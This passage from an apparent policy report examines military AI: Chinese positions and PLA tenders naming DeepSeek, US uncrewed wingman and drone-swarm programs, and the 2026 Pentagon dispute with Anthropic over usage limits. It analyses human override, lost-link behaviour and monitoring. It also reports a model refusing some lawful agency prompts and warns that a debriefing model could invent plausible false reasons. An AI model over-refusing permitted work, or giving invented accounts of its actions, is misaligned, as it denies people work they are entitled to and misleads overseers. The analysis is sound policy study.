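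In 2021 China published a position paper on regulating military AI. It urged governments to keep weapons under human control and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. The paper is not binding, but it makes a stronger statement on override than Directive 3000.09 makes about most weapons. It did not propose banning machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves, and The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* objected that it did not mention restricting them.

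A year later, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" types in a working paper available from UNODA (2022), the UN's disarmament office. The unacceptable type has much the same traits as in 2018. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Many weapons fit neither description. For example, a missile that searches for one type of warship and has no data link after launch isn't acceptable, because no one can suspend it. It doesn't fit the unacceptable type either, because it isn't indiscriminate.

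China's recent statements are more general. In October 2025 its delegation at the UN General Assembly again supported negotiations on a binding agreement. A Chinese paper from later that year, which UNODA (2025) also hosts, calls for military AI that is "people centered", complies with humanitarian law and minimizes collateral casualties.

China has been clearer about nuclear weapons. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Peru in November 2024 not to give AI control over them. Larry Wortzel, an American analyst of the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that this contradicts the "aggressive push" in PLA writings toward AI-enabled attacks at lower levels. The two positions are compatible if China treats nuclear weapons as a special case, as the United States does. But Wortzel's practical concern is reasonable, because an adversary in a crisis may not know which Chinese decisions are being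 made by people and which by AI.

### The studies of Chinese tenders

Most public knowledge of what the PLA buys comes from its own procurement notices. CSET has published three main studies of them. The early one covers contracts from 2020, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who won contracts, and the *Wish List* followed in 2026. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, and Reuters (in the Taipei Times, 2025) each looked for tenders that name DeepSeek.

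| Study | What it examined | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, early study | 343 AI contracts, from more than 66,000 procurement records | 2020 |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 notices of AI contract awards | January 2023 to December 2024 |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for AI proposals | January 2023 to December 2024 |
| Jamestown Foundation | Dozens of documents calling for tools based on DeepSeek | About six months of 2025 |
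| Reuters | A dozen tenders indicating DeepSeek and one naming its rival Qwen, among hundreds of tenders, patents and papers | Tenders from 2025 |

Probasco and colleagues found their 9,000 requests by combining a keyword search with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which also translated the documents. People then read a large subset and checked passages against the Chinese. The researchers defined "AI-related" broadly, to include data collection and hardware that might enable AI. They included some satellite requests even though they couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. They did not count requests by function, because many were too vague or served several purposes, so their study can show that the PLA asked for something but not how often.

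The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a camera detects, so a translated request for "target detection" may be for surveillance rather than an attack. Probasco and colleagues mention this ambiguity in the requests about space.

### What the PLA asked for

Most requests for targeting software concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA wanted programs that could combine radar images, photographs and video, pick out camouflaged people, or recognize submarines from their sound. It also sometimes asked for help assessing damage after a strike. It made many requests for undersea detection, which fits China's concern about American submarines.

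Other requests were for decision-support software, which helps a commander understand a situation and choose what to do. One was for predictions of the "future direction" of political events, based on news and other public information. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also asked for deepfake generators, tools that recognize deepfakes, and a model of how influence campaigns spread through social networks.

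Reuters found more about autonomy than Probasco and colleagues, who set aside most requests for robots and uncrewed vehicles. Two dozen of the tenders and patents Reuters saw were for technology meant to let drones recognize and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. A tender from November 2024 was for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone had fulfilled it.

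The projects were mostly small. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapon system, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. In the study by McFaul and colleagues, the 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Buyers who spend so little on short projects are probably testing ideas.

State-owned defense companies won the largest contracts, but many newer firms won contracts too. McFaul and colleagues identified 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that had won at least twice. Of these, 243 were companies that didn't describe themselves as state-owned, which together won 764 contracts. The PLA's requirements therefore reach many commercial developers, some of whom also sell to civilians.

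### Tenders that name DeepSeek

Requests for language models are among the most recent tenders. McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes several. In August 2025, a PLA unit sought a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a "cluster" of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber operations training ground that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and whose listed functions included "intelligent attack."

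Naming a model in a tender doesn't necessarily demand anything of the company that developed it. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a contractor can download one and build a military product around it without a contract with DeepSeek. Jamestown found that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. If the PLA wanted a reliable stop command, the contractor would have to add it, and DeepSeek might never hear of the requirement. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

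Such tenders are few. The dozens of documents Jamestown saw came from a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and Reuters couldn't verify all of the tenders among them. The tenders still show that parts of the PLA were ready to try commercial language models in command systems while the PLA's own researchers were still reporting that such models gave unstable advice.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in a research summary that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify the figures. If they are right, a commander with only a minute to decide can't check the system's work by ordinary staff methods and has to rely on earlier tests or on an explanation from the system.

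### Override, explainability and reliability in the specifications

None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe includes a stop command for an AI system. The request about 80 aircraft comes closest, since it concerns control over long distances, but the study doesn't mention what the aircraft should do if an operator cancels an attack or the link fails. Another request for a system to coordinate autonomous machines included "online feedback" on scheduling decisions by people or software. This feedback could let a person correct a plan, but the wording doesn't require that.

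The published examples also don't require explainability, such as having a system give reasons for choosing a target, even though the lack of it is one of the main complaints in the Chinese journals. Some requests were for displays to help people notice unusual activity on a network, but a clear display of data doesn't explain how a model reached its conclusion.

Reliability appears more often in PLA requests, usually as a measure of performance. One specified cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. Another required up to 97% accuracy in identifying a person from a picture taken at a 60-degree angle. A supplier could fail either requirement if the contract repeated it and defined the test. The PLA also asked for face recognition that resists attempts to fool it, and for three benchmark datasets to go with a deepfake detector.

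These figures come mainly from security systems for military bases, so they don't show that the PLA sets equally strict standards for weapons. A high accuracy rate is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

Some evidence suggests that the PLA pays for better testing. McFaul and colleagues list a contract to develop measures for verifying the performance of sensors on a drone. A subsidiary of China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned company that builds missiles and drones, won it. The contract's title suggests that it responds to the complaint about missing test standards, but the title doesn't specify what the drone must do to pass.

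The missing terms on override and explainability are only weak evidence that the PLA doesn't require either. The CSET researchers studied which capabilities the PLA wanted and didn't report searching for words such as "controllable" or "explainable". Others can't easily run that search, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

### Do the tenders follow doctrine?

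The functions in the tenders fit intelligentized warfare well. A force that plans to paralyze an enemy's networks would want to combine data, find submarines and follow satellites. But the studies selected documents because they concerned AI, so a match with a doctrine about AI is to be expected. A fairer test would compare AI with the rest of the PLA's purchases. CSET's early study found that, three years after Xi's speech, only about 1.9% of the public contracts awarded between April and November 2020 were related to AI or autonomy.

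Imitation of the United States could also explain much of the match between Chinese doctrine and PLA requests. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that some PLA requests closely resemble an American program to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. They also compare the PLA's demand for cheap drones with the Pentagon's Replicator program. A PLA officer may have requested a drone swarm because Chinese doctrine favors one, because the Americans were buying one, or because drones had proved useful in Ukraine.

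The requests for psychological warfare are better evidence that doctrine matters. The PLA treats people's perceptions and beliefs as a "cognitive domain" of war, and its requests use similar terms. One was for "cognitive domain information" from across the internet, and another was meant to support "cognitive countermeasure" tasks. Shared vocabulary doesn't prove that a doctrinal text caused the purchase, since an official may use fashionable terms to win funding. But these requests follow a distinctively Chinese idea, so it is less likely that the PLA is simply copying another military.

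The published tenders don't visibly follow China's diplomatic position or its specialists' warnings on human control. If the PLA applied the 2022 paper's rule that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time, a specification for an armed drone might set a time limit for obeying a stop command. No published example contains such a clause. One innocent explanation is that most of these projects were prototypes or components, and a buyer may add a stop command only when a prototype becomes a weapon. Britain's early notices for autonomous systems are also vague about human control.

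### What remains secret

The public notices probably overrepresent commercial software and underrepresent weapons. Probasco and colleagues believe that the PLA publishes them partly to attract companies that haven't worked for it before. Established weapons makers can instead receive classified requirements, which may contain detailed rules on control. A public tender could also cite a restricted military standard that contains such rules. The classified documents could equally demand more autonomy than China's diplomats would want to defend.

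The PLA decides what to publish and how long to leave it online. Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly it asked for sensitive tools, including ones for cyberattacks and targeting satellites, so it evidently doesn't hide everything embarrassing. But outsiders can't tell whether the notices they see are typical. A request also doesn't show that a supplier delivered a working system or that any unit adopted it, and neither do patents or parades. CNAS (2024) pointed out that whether a vehicle has a crew on board indicates little about how far it can act by itself.

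Requests for armed drones and ground robots are the public documents most likely to mention a stop command. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. Researchers could search those requests for terms on human control.

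## US uncrewed combat aircraft and drone swarms, from concept to specification

American officials discuss their armed drones more openly than the PLA does, so outsiders can trace how an idea about future war became a software requirement. Two Pentagon examples are the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program for uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, and a competition for software that lets one person direct a group of drones, robot boats and ground vehicles.

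### The uncrewed wingman

A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for steering a second aircraft, so under the CCA concept the pilot gives the uncrewed jet a task and software does the flying. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes aircraft that respond to "intent-based commands", so that one operator can manage several of them. For example, a pilot might order two CCAs to keep enemy fighters away from a tanker, and the software would work out where each should fly. People delegate procedural work to the machines and keep the decisions that need judgment. The Air Force wants about 1,000 of these aircraft, including more than 150 by the end of the decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

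This idea predates the Air Force's doctrine on AI. By 2018 the service's research laboratory was working on autonomy software that didn't depend on a particular aircraft, in experiments called Skyborg, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1 in April 2025, after it had given the two competing prototypes their fighter designations. The note is a preliminary text for the service's own personnel and lacks the authority of full doctrine.

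Doctrine for the CCAs themselves will come later still. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, an account of a 2026 panel, lists doctrine alongside training and maintenance among the things the service still has to build. An Experimental Operations Unit is working out tactics and procedures. If its pilots find that the software scouts well but is poor at telling friend from enemy, those strengths and weaknesses will probably shape the doctrine.

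### Flight software and mission software

The Air Force divides a CCA's software into two parts. Flight software comes with the aircraft and keeps it stable and safe. Mission software, which officials compare to the pilot, decides how to carry out an order and directs the flight software. The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of government-owned standard interfaces. The table shows how they might divide the work if a pilot ordered a CCA to protect a tanker.

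| Who or what | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | Sets the task and its limits | "Keep enemy fighters away from the tanker" |
| Mission software | Chooses the tactics | Moves between the tanker and an approaching aircraft |
| Flight software | Flies the aircraft safely | Makes the turn without stalling |

The Air Force wanted this division largely for commercial reasons. It can now buy mission software separately from the aircraft and switch suppliers. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a web page promoting the architecture, claims that mission software can move between aircraft in hours rather than months. Ben Bradley of Shield AI, which makes mission software called Hivemind, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integration with a new type of aircraft takes weeks.

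The division also has a safety benefit, because suppliers can update the mission software often without risking the aircraft's airworthiness, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* explains. The benefit is limited to flight safety, since the aircraft can still attack the wrong target.

Open Arsenal also advertises the ability to send new behaviors to the entire uncrewed fleet simultaneously. An urgent correction could reach every aircraft quickly, but so could a new fault. If CCAs ever need the senior review under Directive 3000.09, a large enough change to their algorithms could require a second review.

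### From a pilot's intent to a software interface

The concept is that CCAs "respond to intent-based commands" from a pilot. The clearest public requirement is that "continuous A-GRA compliance is required for all vendors", which concerns how pieces of software connect. A supplier could fail this requirement if its software did not work through the standard interfaces, but software that passed could still misinterpret a pilot's intent.

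The architecture could make override more dependable if a pilot's "abort" command goes straight to the flight software, because the aircraft could then break off whatever the mission software was doing. If the command goes to the mission software instead, every supplier has to make it work, and the pilot has to rely on the software she is trying to stop. The Air Force's announcements don't explain which route the command takes, though the detailed interface documents may.

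The Air Force is using payment terms to obtain behavior that an interface standard can't specify. It will pay the full license fee only if the mission software provides a combat capability that fits operators' needs and feedback. Six companies hold the basic contract. Three of them, Anduril, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, won further awards for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can license software from any of the six during the six-year contract.

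This arrangement gives pilots some influence over how predictable the software is. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, wants people to be able to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs" of the software. A developer whose aircraft baffles its pilots may get poor feedback and lose part of its fee. The fee may do less to improve the override command, because pilots rarely need to abort an attack and so can seldom judge how well the command works. The Air Force also chose the three companies for their ability to meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements", which gives them a reason to focus on features that pilots will notice within six months.

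### What the test flights showed

The first CCA prototype to fly was General Atomics' YFQ-42A, in 2025. Its flights contributed data on airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission systems integration, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that Collins and Shield AI had started flights with their mission software. The service's *Air Force validates open architecture* calls these flights semi-autonomous. Collins's software, Sidekick, flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent it commands. Shield AI's Hivemind flew Anduril's YFQ-44A, which switched mid-flight to Anduril's own mission software, Lattice.

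Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programs, said that Sidekick and Hivemind "performed as expected". Those expectations were modest. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, compared the software to a student pilot who must first show that they can stay in their assigned space and avoid other aircraft.

The midair switch is the most interesting result for override. It showed that control can pass from one piece of mission software to another while the aircraft keeps flying. An operator who distrusted the software could in principle use the same mechanism to replace it. But this was a planned handover, which is easier than taking control from software in the middle of an attack. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft came slightly closer to that case when it flew a patrol and target engagement maneuvers under Hivemind, then switched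 back to Northrop's own software.

The Navy has used the same architecture to test how uncrewed aircraft carry out a broad order. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, described an exercise in which a virtual F/A-18 fighter directed BQM-177A drones to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter them, the drones responded according to their task. With armed drones, it would matter a great deal whether the pilot had to approve each shot.

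The word "semi-autonomous" doesn't necessarily answer that question. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but the Air Force also uses the term to describe how an aircraft flies. An aircraft could need frequent instructions about where to go and still choose its own targets, or it could fly a whole mission by itself and wait for a person to choose the targets.

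Jensen also wants pilots to debrief the software after a flight, as they debrief one another. He would like to ask a large language model why the aircraft did something at a certain moment. Such a tool is still in development. It could mislead people by giving a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the maneuver. Testers would have to compare its answers with recorded data, or change the supposed cause in a simulation and see whether the aircraft behaved differently.

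The Air Force planned to make progress toward releasing weapons in 2026 and to hold a demonstration in which an F-22 pilot directs a stand-in for a CCA. Such tests could show more about human control over an attack than the February flights did.

### Losing contact with the aircraft

In March 2026 Shield AI (2026) promoted Hivemind as software that understands a commander's intent and carries it out where "the datalink goes dark". This is useful against an enemy that jams radio signals, but it makes human override harder. If a CCA loses its link while closing on an apparent enemy fighter, and the pilot then learns that the target is friendly, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

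A designer could make the CCA hold its fire whenever it loses contact. That would protect the friendly aircraft, but an enemy could then disarm every CCA by jamming it. If the CCA can still fire without contact, jamming doesn't protect the enemy, but nobody can correct a mistake. A compromise might let it finish an attack a pilot has already approved but not start another. The Air Force has not announced which of these it requires. The directive's limits on time and area would reduce the possible harm without restoring the pilot's control.

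### From Replicator to a swarm challenge

The Pentagon started Replicator in 2023 to acquire thousands of small, highly autonomous drones quickly. The program missed an important delivery goal in August 2025, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group carried on its work. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) calls the group essentially a rebranding of Replicator. By then the Pentagon was also worried about how to use so many drones, since commanders can't spare an operator for each one.

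In January 2026 the group, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched a challenge with up to $100 million in awards for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch orders into instructions for many different machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted people to give orders in plain language that covers "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to DIU's announcement (2026).

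Companies had 12 days to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within 10 days of hearing the result, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Companies that failed one stage could not enter the next, while those that performed well could move straight to follow-on contracts. This schedule rewards software that works in a demonstration and leaves little time to look for rare failures, such as a stop order that the software misinterprets once in a thousand attempts.

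### What the challenge asked for

The table combines DIU's announcement with the guidance to companies that Breaking Defense quoted.

| Subject | What the organizers wanted | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders | Software that understands common military commands, such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" | What to do with an unclear order |
| Authorization | A human as "the ethical decision maker" | Who approves an attack, and when |
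| Stopping | Software that understands "hold position" | How fast the drones must obey, and whether this order takes priority over others |
| Lost links | Software that works when communications come and go | What the drones may do while nobody can reach them |
| Reporting back | A realistic display of the state of communications and of what the drones are doing by themselves | How often the display must update |

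The detailed guidance may fill some of these gaps. AI Spectrum India's *The US Defence Announces 100M Prize for AI Orchastrator* reported that the requirements also included keeping logs for oversight and selecting actions from "platform playbooks". Playbooks would make the machines more predictable if they limited each one to maneuvers that testers had already checked. Logs wouldn't prevent mistakes, but they would let investigators reconstruct them.

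Donovan said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The corresponding sentence in the guidance requires "realistic representations of communications availability and autonomous behavior, preventing false assumptions of control". It omits "always" and "why". It allows for times when operators lose contact, and requires a display that makes this obvious.

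That demand is more realistic, and testers could check it. They could cut the links to three of ten drones, and the supplier would fail if its display still showed all ten as under control. The requirement would also help an operator avoid sending orders to drones that can't receive them, but it wouldn't give her a way to stop those drones.

### Who authorizes an attack

Defense One described the challenge as an attempt to subordinate drones "to a human, or at least to human judgment", and noted that the second version is closer to Pentagon policy. The difference had already appeared in Swarm Forge, an experiment the Pentagon's research branch held a few days before the launch, in which one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said that the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion, which supplied the software,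 told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Under Directive 3000.09, a swarm that works as Auterion described is semi-autonomous, but one in which the lead drone chooses the targets is not.

DIU set a firmer rule in a separate challenge on sea mines. It specified a vehicle that sends an operations center enough information to identify a mine, so that a human can authorize its destruction. Requiring approval for each target is easier with mines, because a mine usually stays in place while someone examines the information. In the swarm challenge, waiting for approval of every target would work against the aim of "increased speed and tempo".

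NSIN's *Project GI* (2025) describes another drone challenge, a search for drones that can fight where an enemy contests the radio spectrum. Its examples of desired solutions include ones that "guarantee two-way communication" between the drone and its operator, which would preserve the operator's ability to override the drone despite jamming. The swarm challenge asks for software that can cope when the link fails, and Chinese military writers are divided over the same choice. No company can guarantee a link in every condition, so a cautious buyer would also want rules for what the drone does when the link is lost.

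### When translation becomes a decision

OpenAI joined the challenge as a partner of two defense companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reported that several defense officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation.

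This limit is sensible, but translating an order can involve deciding what it permits. One sample order in the guidance tells the drones to "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", but doesn't define a threat or specify what the drones should do if one appears. If a fishing boat crosses the line, the software might tell the drones to keep waiting, follow the boat or attack it. A language model that turned the order into permission to attack would have made an important decision without any formal authority over targets. Buyers could reduce this risk by requiring the software to repeat its interpretation to the commander before the drones act, though that would delay them.

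Stop orders have a similar problem. A spoken "break off" has to pass through speech recognition and perhaps a language model, and either could misinterpret it in the noise of battle. A physical stop button that bypassed both would be more dependable. DIU includes touch as a form of input, which would allow such a button, but the published material doesn't require one.

The later stages bring the software closer to the use of force. According to Bloomberg, they cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", a phrase that probably means a whole mission and might include the strike itself. A company that agreed only to have its model translate orders may see it become part of a product that does much more.

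Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google submitted one of the successful proposals to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal.

The stages were to take about six months, but the challenge was still unfinished on 19 November, when the Department of War said it would publish the results once the challenge ended. The evaluation covered how well operators could "task, manage and understand" autonomous systems, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). If the results include how often operators misjudged what the drones were doing, they will be useful evidence on predictability,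 much more so than a ranking of companies by speed.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon spent the second half of 2026 bringing its drone programs under common management. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it. Max Strasiser, the team's chief operating officer, also spoke for the orchestrator program in November, so the software will probably be important to the new command. Each military service is to create its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

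As of 5 December 2026, the command is still a plan. Vincent reported that Project Agincourt's memo of 30 November set deadlines of 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's powers and 7 January 2027 for sending the President a choice of commander. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but if Congress doesn't pass any, the memo allows for the Secretary to delegate powers he already has.

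It isn't settled whether the command will write doctrine. Its published mission doesn't mention doctrine, but Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" and said that autonomy has "enormous implications" for doctrine, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The closest precedent is Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment and is responsible for developing special operations doctrine under Section 167 of Title 10 of the US Code. If Congress uses that law as a model, the new command will also buy equipment and write doctrine.

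Hegseth intends to "fuse procurement with operations". If a command that combined the two also wrote doctrine, it could put a rule on human control directly into a specification. For example, if its doctrine required that a commander be able to recall a swarm within ten seconds, its buyers could put the same limit in the next contract. But they would also be under pressure to deliver quickly. If the recall took too long, the command could relax its doctrine instead of sending the software back to the supplier.

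## The 2026 Pentagon AI strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

The swarm challenge was for a single product, but a strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 covers every AI model the Pentagon buys, including language models that companies have already trained for civilian customers. Within two months, one of the memorandum's demands had led to a break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the language model Claude.

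### What the memorandum orders

The Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. Its AI strategy starts seven projects, including GenAI.mil, which gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for work ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Most of the orders that affect how models behave are in a passage titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

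| Order | Who must carry it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models | Chief Digital and AI Office | 90 days (9 April 2026) |
| Put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services | Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment | 180 days (8 July 2026) |
| Use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" | The whole department | None |
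| Bring existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum | Chief Digital and AI Office | None |
| Arrange with vendors to deploy new models within 30 days of public release, also a primary buying criterion | Chief Digital and AI Office | None |

The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in fall 2025, months before the memorandum and without waiting for standard wording. In August 2026, after the deadline, a federal court in California described the requirement by citing the memorandum rather than a finished clause, so it is unclear from the ruling whether officials had issued one.

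The objectivity criterion targets models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. The memorandum doesn't define objectivity, and a supplier can't fail the criterion until a benchmark has a passing score. A benchmark could consist of 500 factual questions about military history, scored by the number of false answers. Scoring answers about whether a planned strike is proportionate would be much harder, because the score might only measure agreement with whoever wrote the test. The benchmarks were due in April, but the deadline doesn't show that officials finished them. The Pentagon's stated reasons for excluding Anthropic did not include a failed objectivity test.

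The memorandum also tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment", which could mean agreement among offices or a model's fit with its users' intentions. If it means a model's fit, an official could cite the sentence to justify fielding a model with known faults in following instructions. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing, but many of the models in question fall outside it because they are not weapons.

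### Three ways to limit a model

A developer can limit how an armed force uses a model by contract, by training, or by technical control of the service. If the contract bans using the model to choose targets but the developer has done nothing else, a soldier who asks the model to choose a target may well get an answer. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, it refuses even when the contract allows them. If the developer runs the service on its own servers, it can cut off the soldier's access.

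The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out which of these limits Anthropic had. The Pentagon used a separate version of the model, Claude Gov, which Anthropic supplied through partner companies.

| Limit | Anthropic's position at the Pentagon | Demand or action that touched it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | A usage policy ruled out two uses, but Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see how the department used Claude | The "any lawful use" clause |
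| Trained refusals | Anthropic's training shaped how each version responded | The objectivity criterion, in part, and later the Pentagon's worry about hidden changes in new versions |
| Technical control | Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, but it trained every replacement | The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk |

In the commercial version of Claude, separate software can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

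The "any lawful use" clause permits uses of a model but doesn't prevent the model from refusing them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency's work was presumably lawful, but an "any lawful use" clause would not have changed the model's answers. Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A buyer who wants to limit refusals could require that "the model shall refuse no more than one in 100 lawful requests in the government's test set". A supplier whose model failed that test would have to change the model.

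### From two exclusions to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Throughout this time, Anthropic prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

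The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering.

"Lethal autonomous warfare" is not a category in Directive 3000.09, so it wouldn't be obvious where the exclusion began. It would presumably cover a drone that picks its own targets, but it is less clear whether Claude could rank targets for an operator who approves long lists of them in a few seconds.

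On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. Or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while compelling its supply implies that it is essential.

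Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that ban had no statutory basis. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

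### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that the elected President and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives. If every supplier added its own bans, the rules for American forces would depend on whose software a unit used. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". An officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception, yet Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to an exclusion.

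Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Refusing to sell a product for a certain purpose is a much weaker power than a veto, because the government can still buy elsewhere. But the difference shrinks once a force depends on the product. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, which may be longer than a commander in the middle of a campaign has.

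Another weakness in the Pentagon's argument is that the "any lawful use" clause leaves many of the practical limits to the officials who want to use the model. Congress has left much of the detail on human control to the department. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own order, and breaking an internal order doesn't necessarily make a use of force unlawful.

Anthropic's best argument was that it knew where its product fails. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei told the department that the limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A model that misreads one report in a thousand is still useful for summarizing reports, but it is too unreliable for a system in which each misreading can launch a missile. Anthropic also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible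 that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could read and cross-reference everybody's public posts, which is far more than a human analyst could read.

The Pentagon could reply that it runs its own tests and doesn't need a supplier to decide when a system is ready. If reliability is the problem, a contract could allow the use once the model passes an agreed test, whereas a ban stays in place however good the model becomes. Reliability also wasn't Anthropic's only reason for the limits. It told the court that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values", so a more reliable Claude might not have ended the dispute. If surveillance law is out of date, the usual remedy is for Congress to change it. Anthropic's position is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because a developer has special knowledge of its model's errors but no special authority on privacy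 law.

### The worry about the next version

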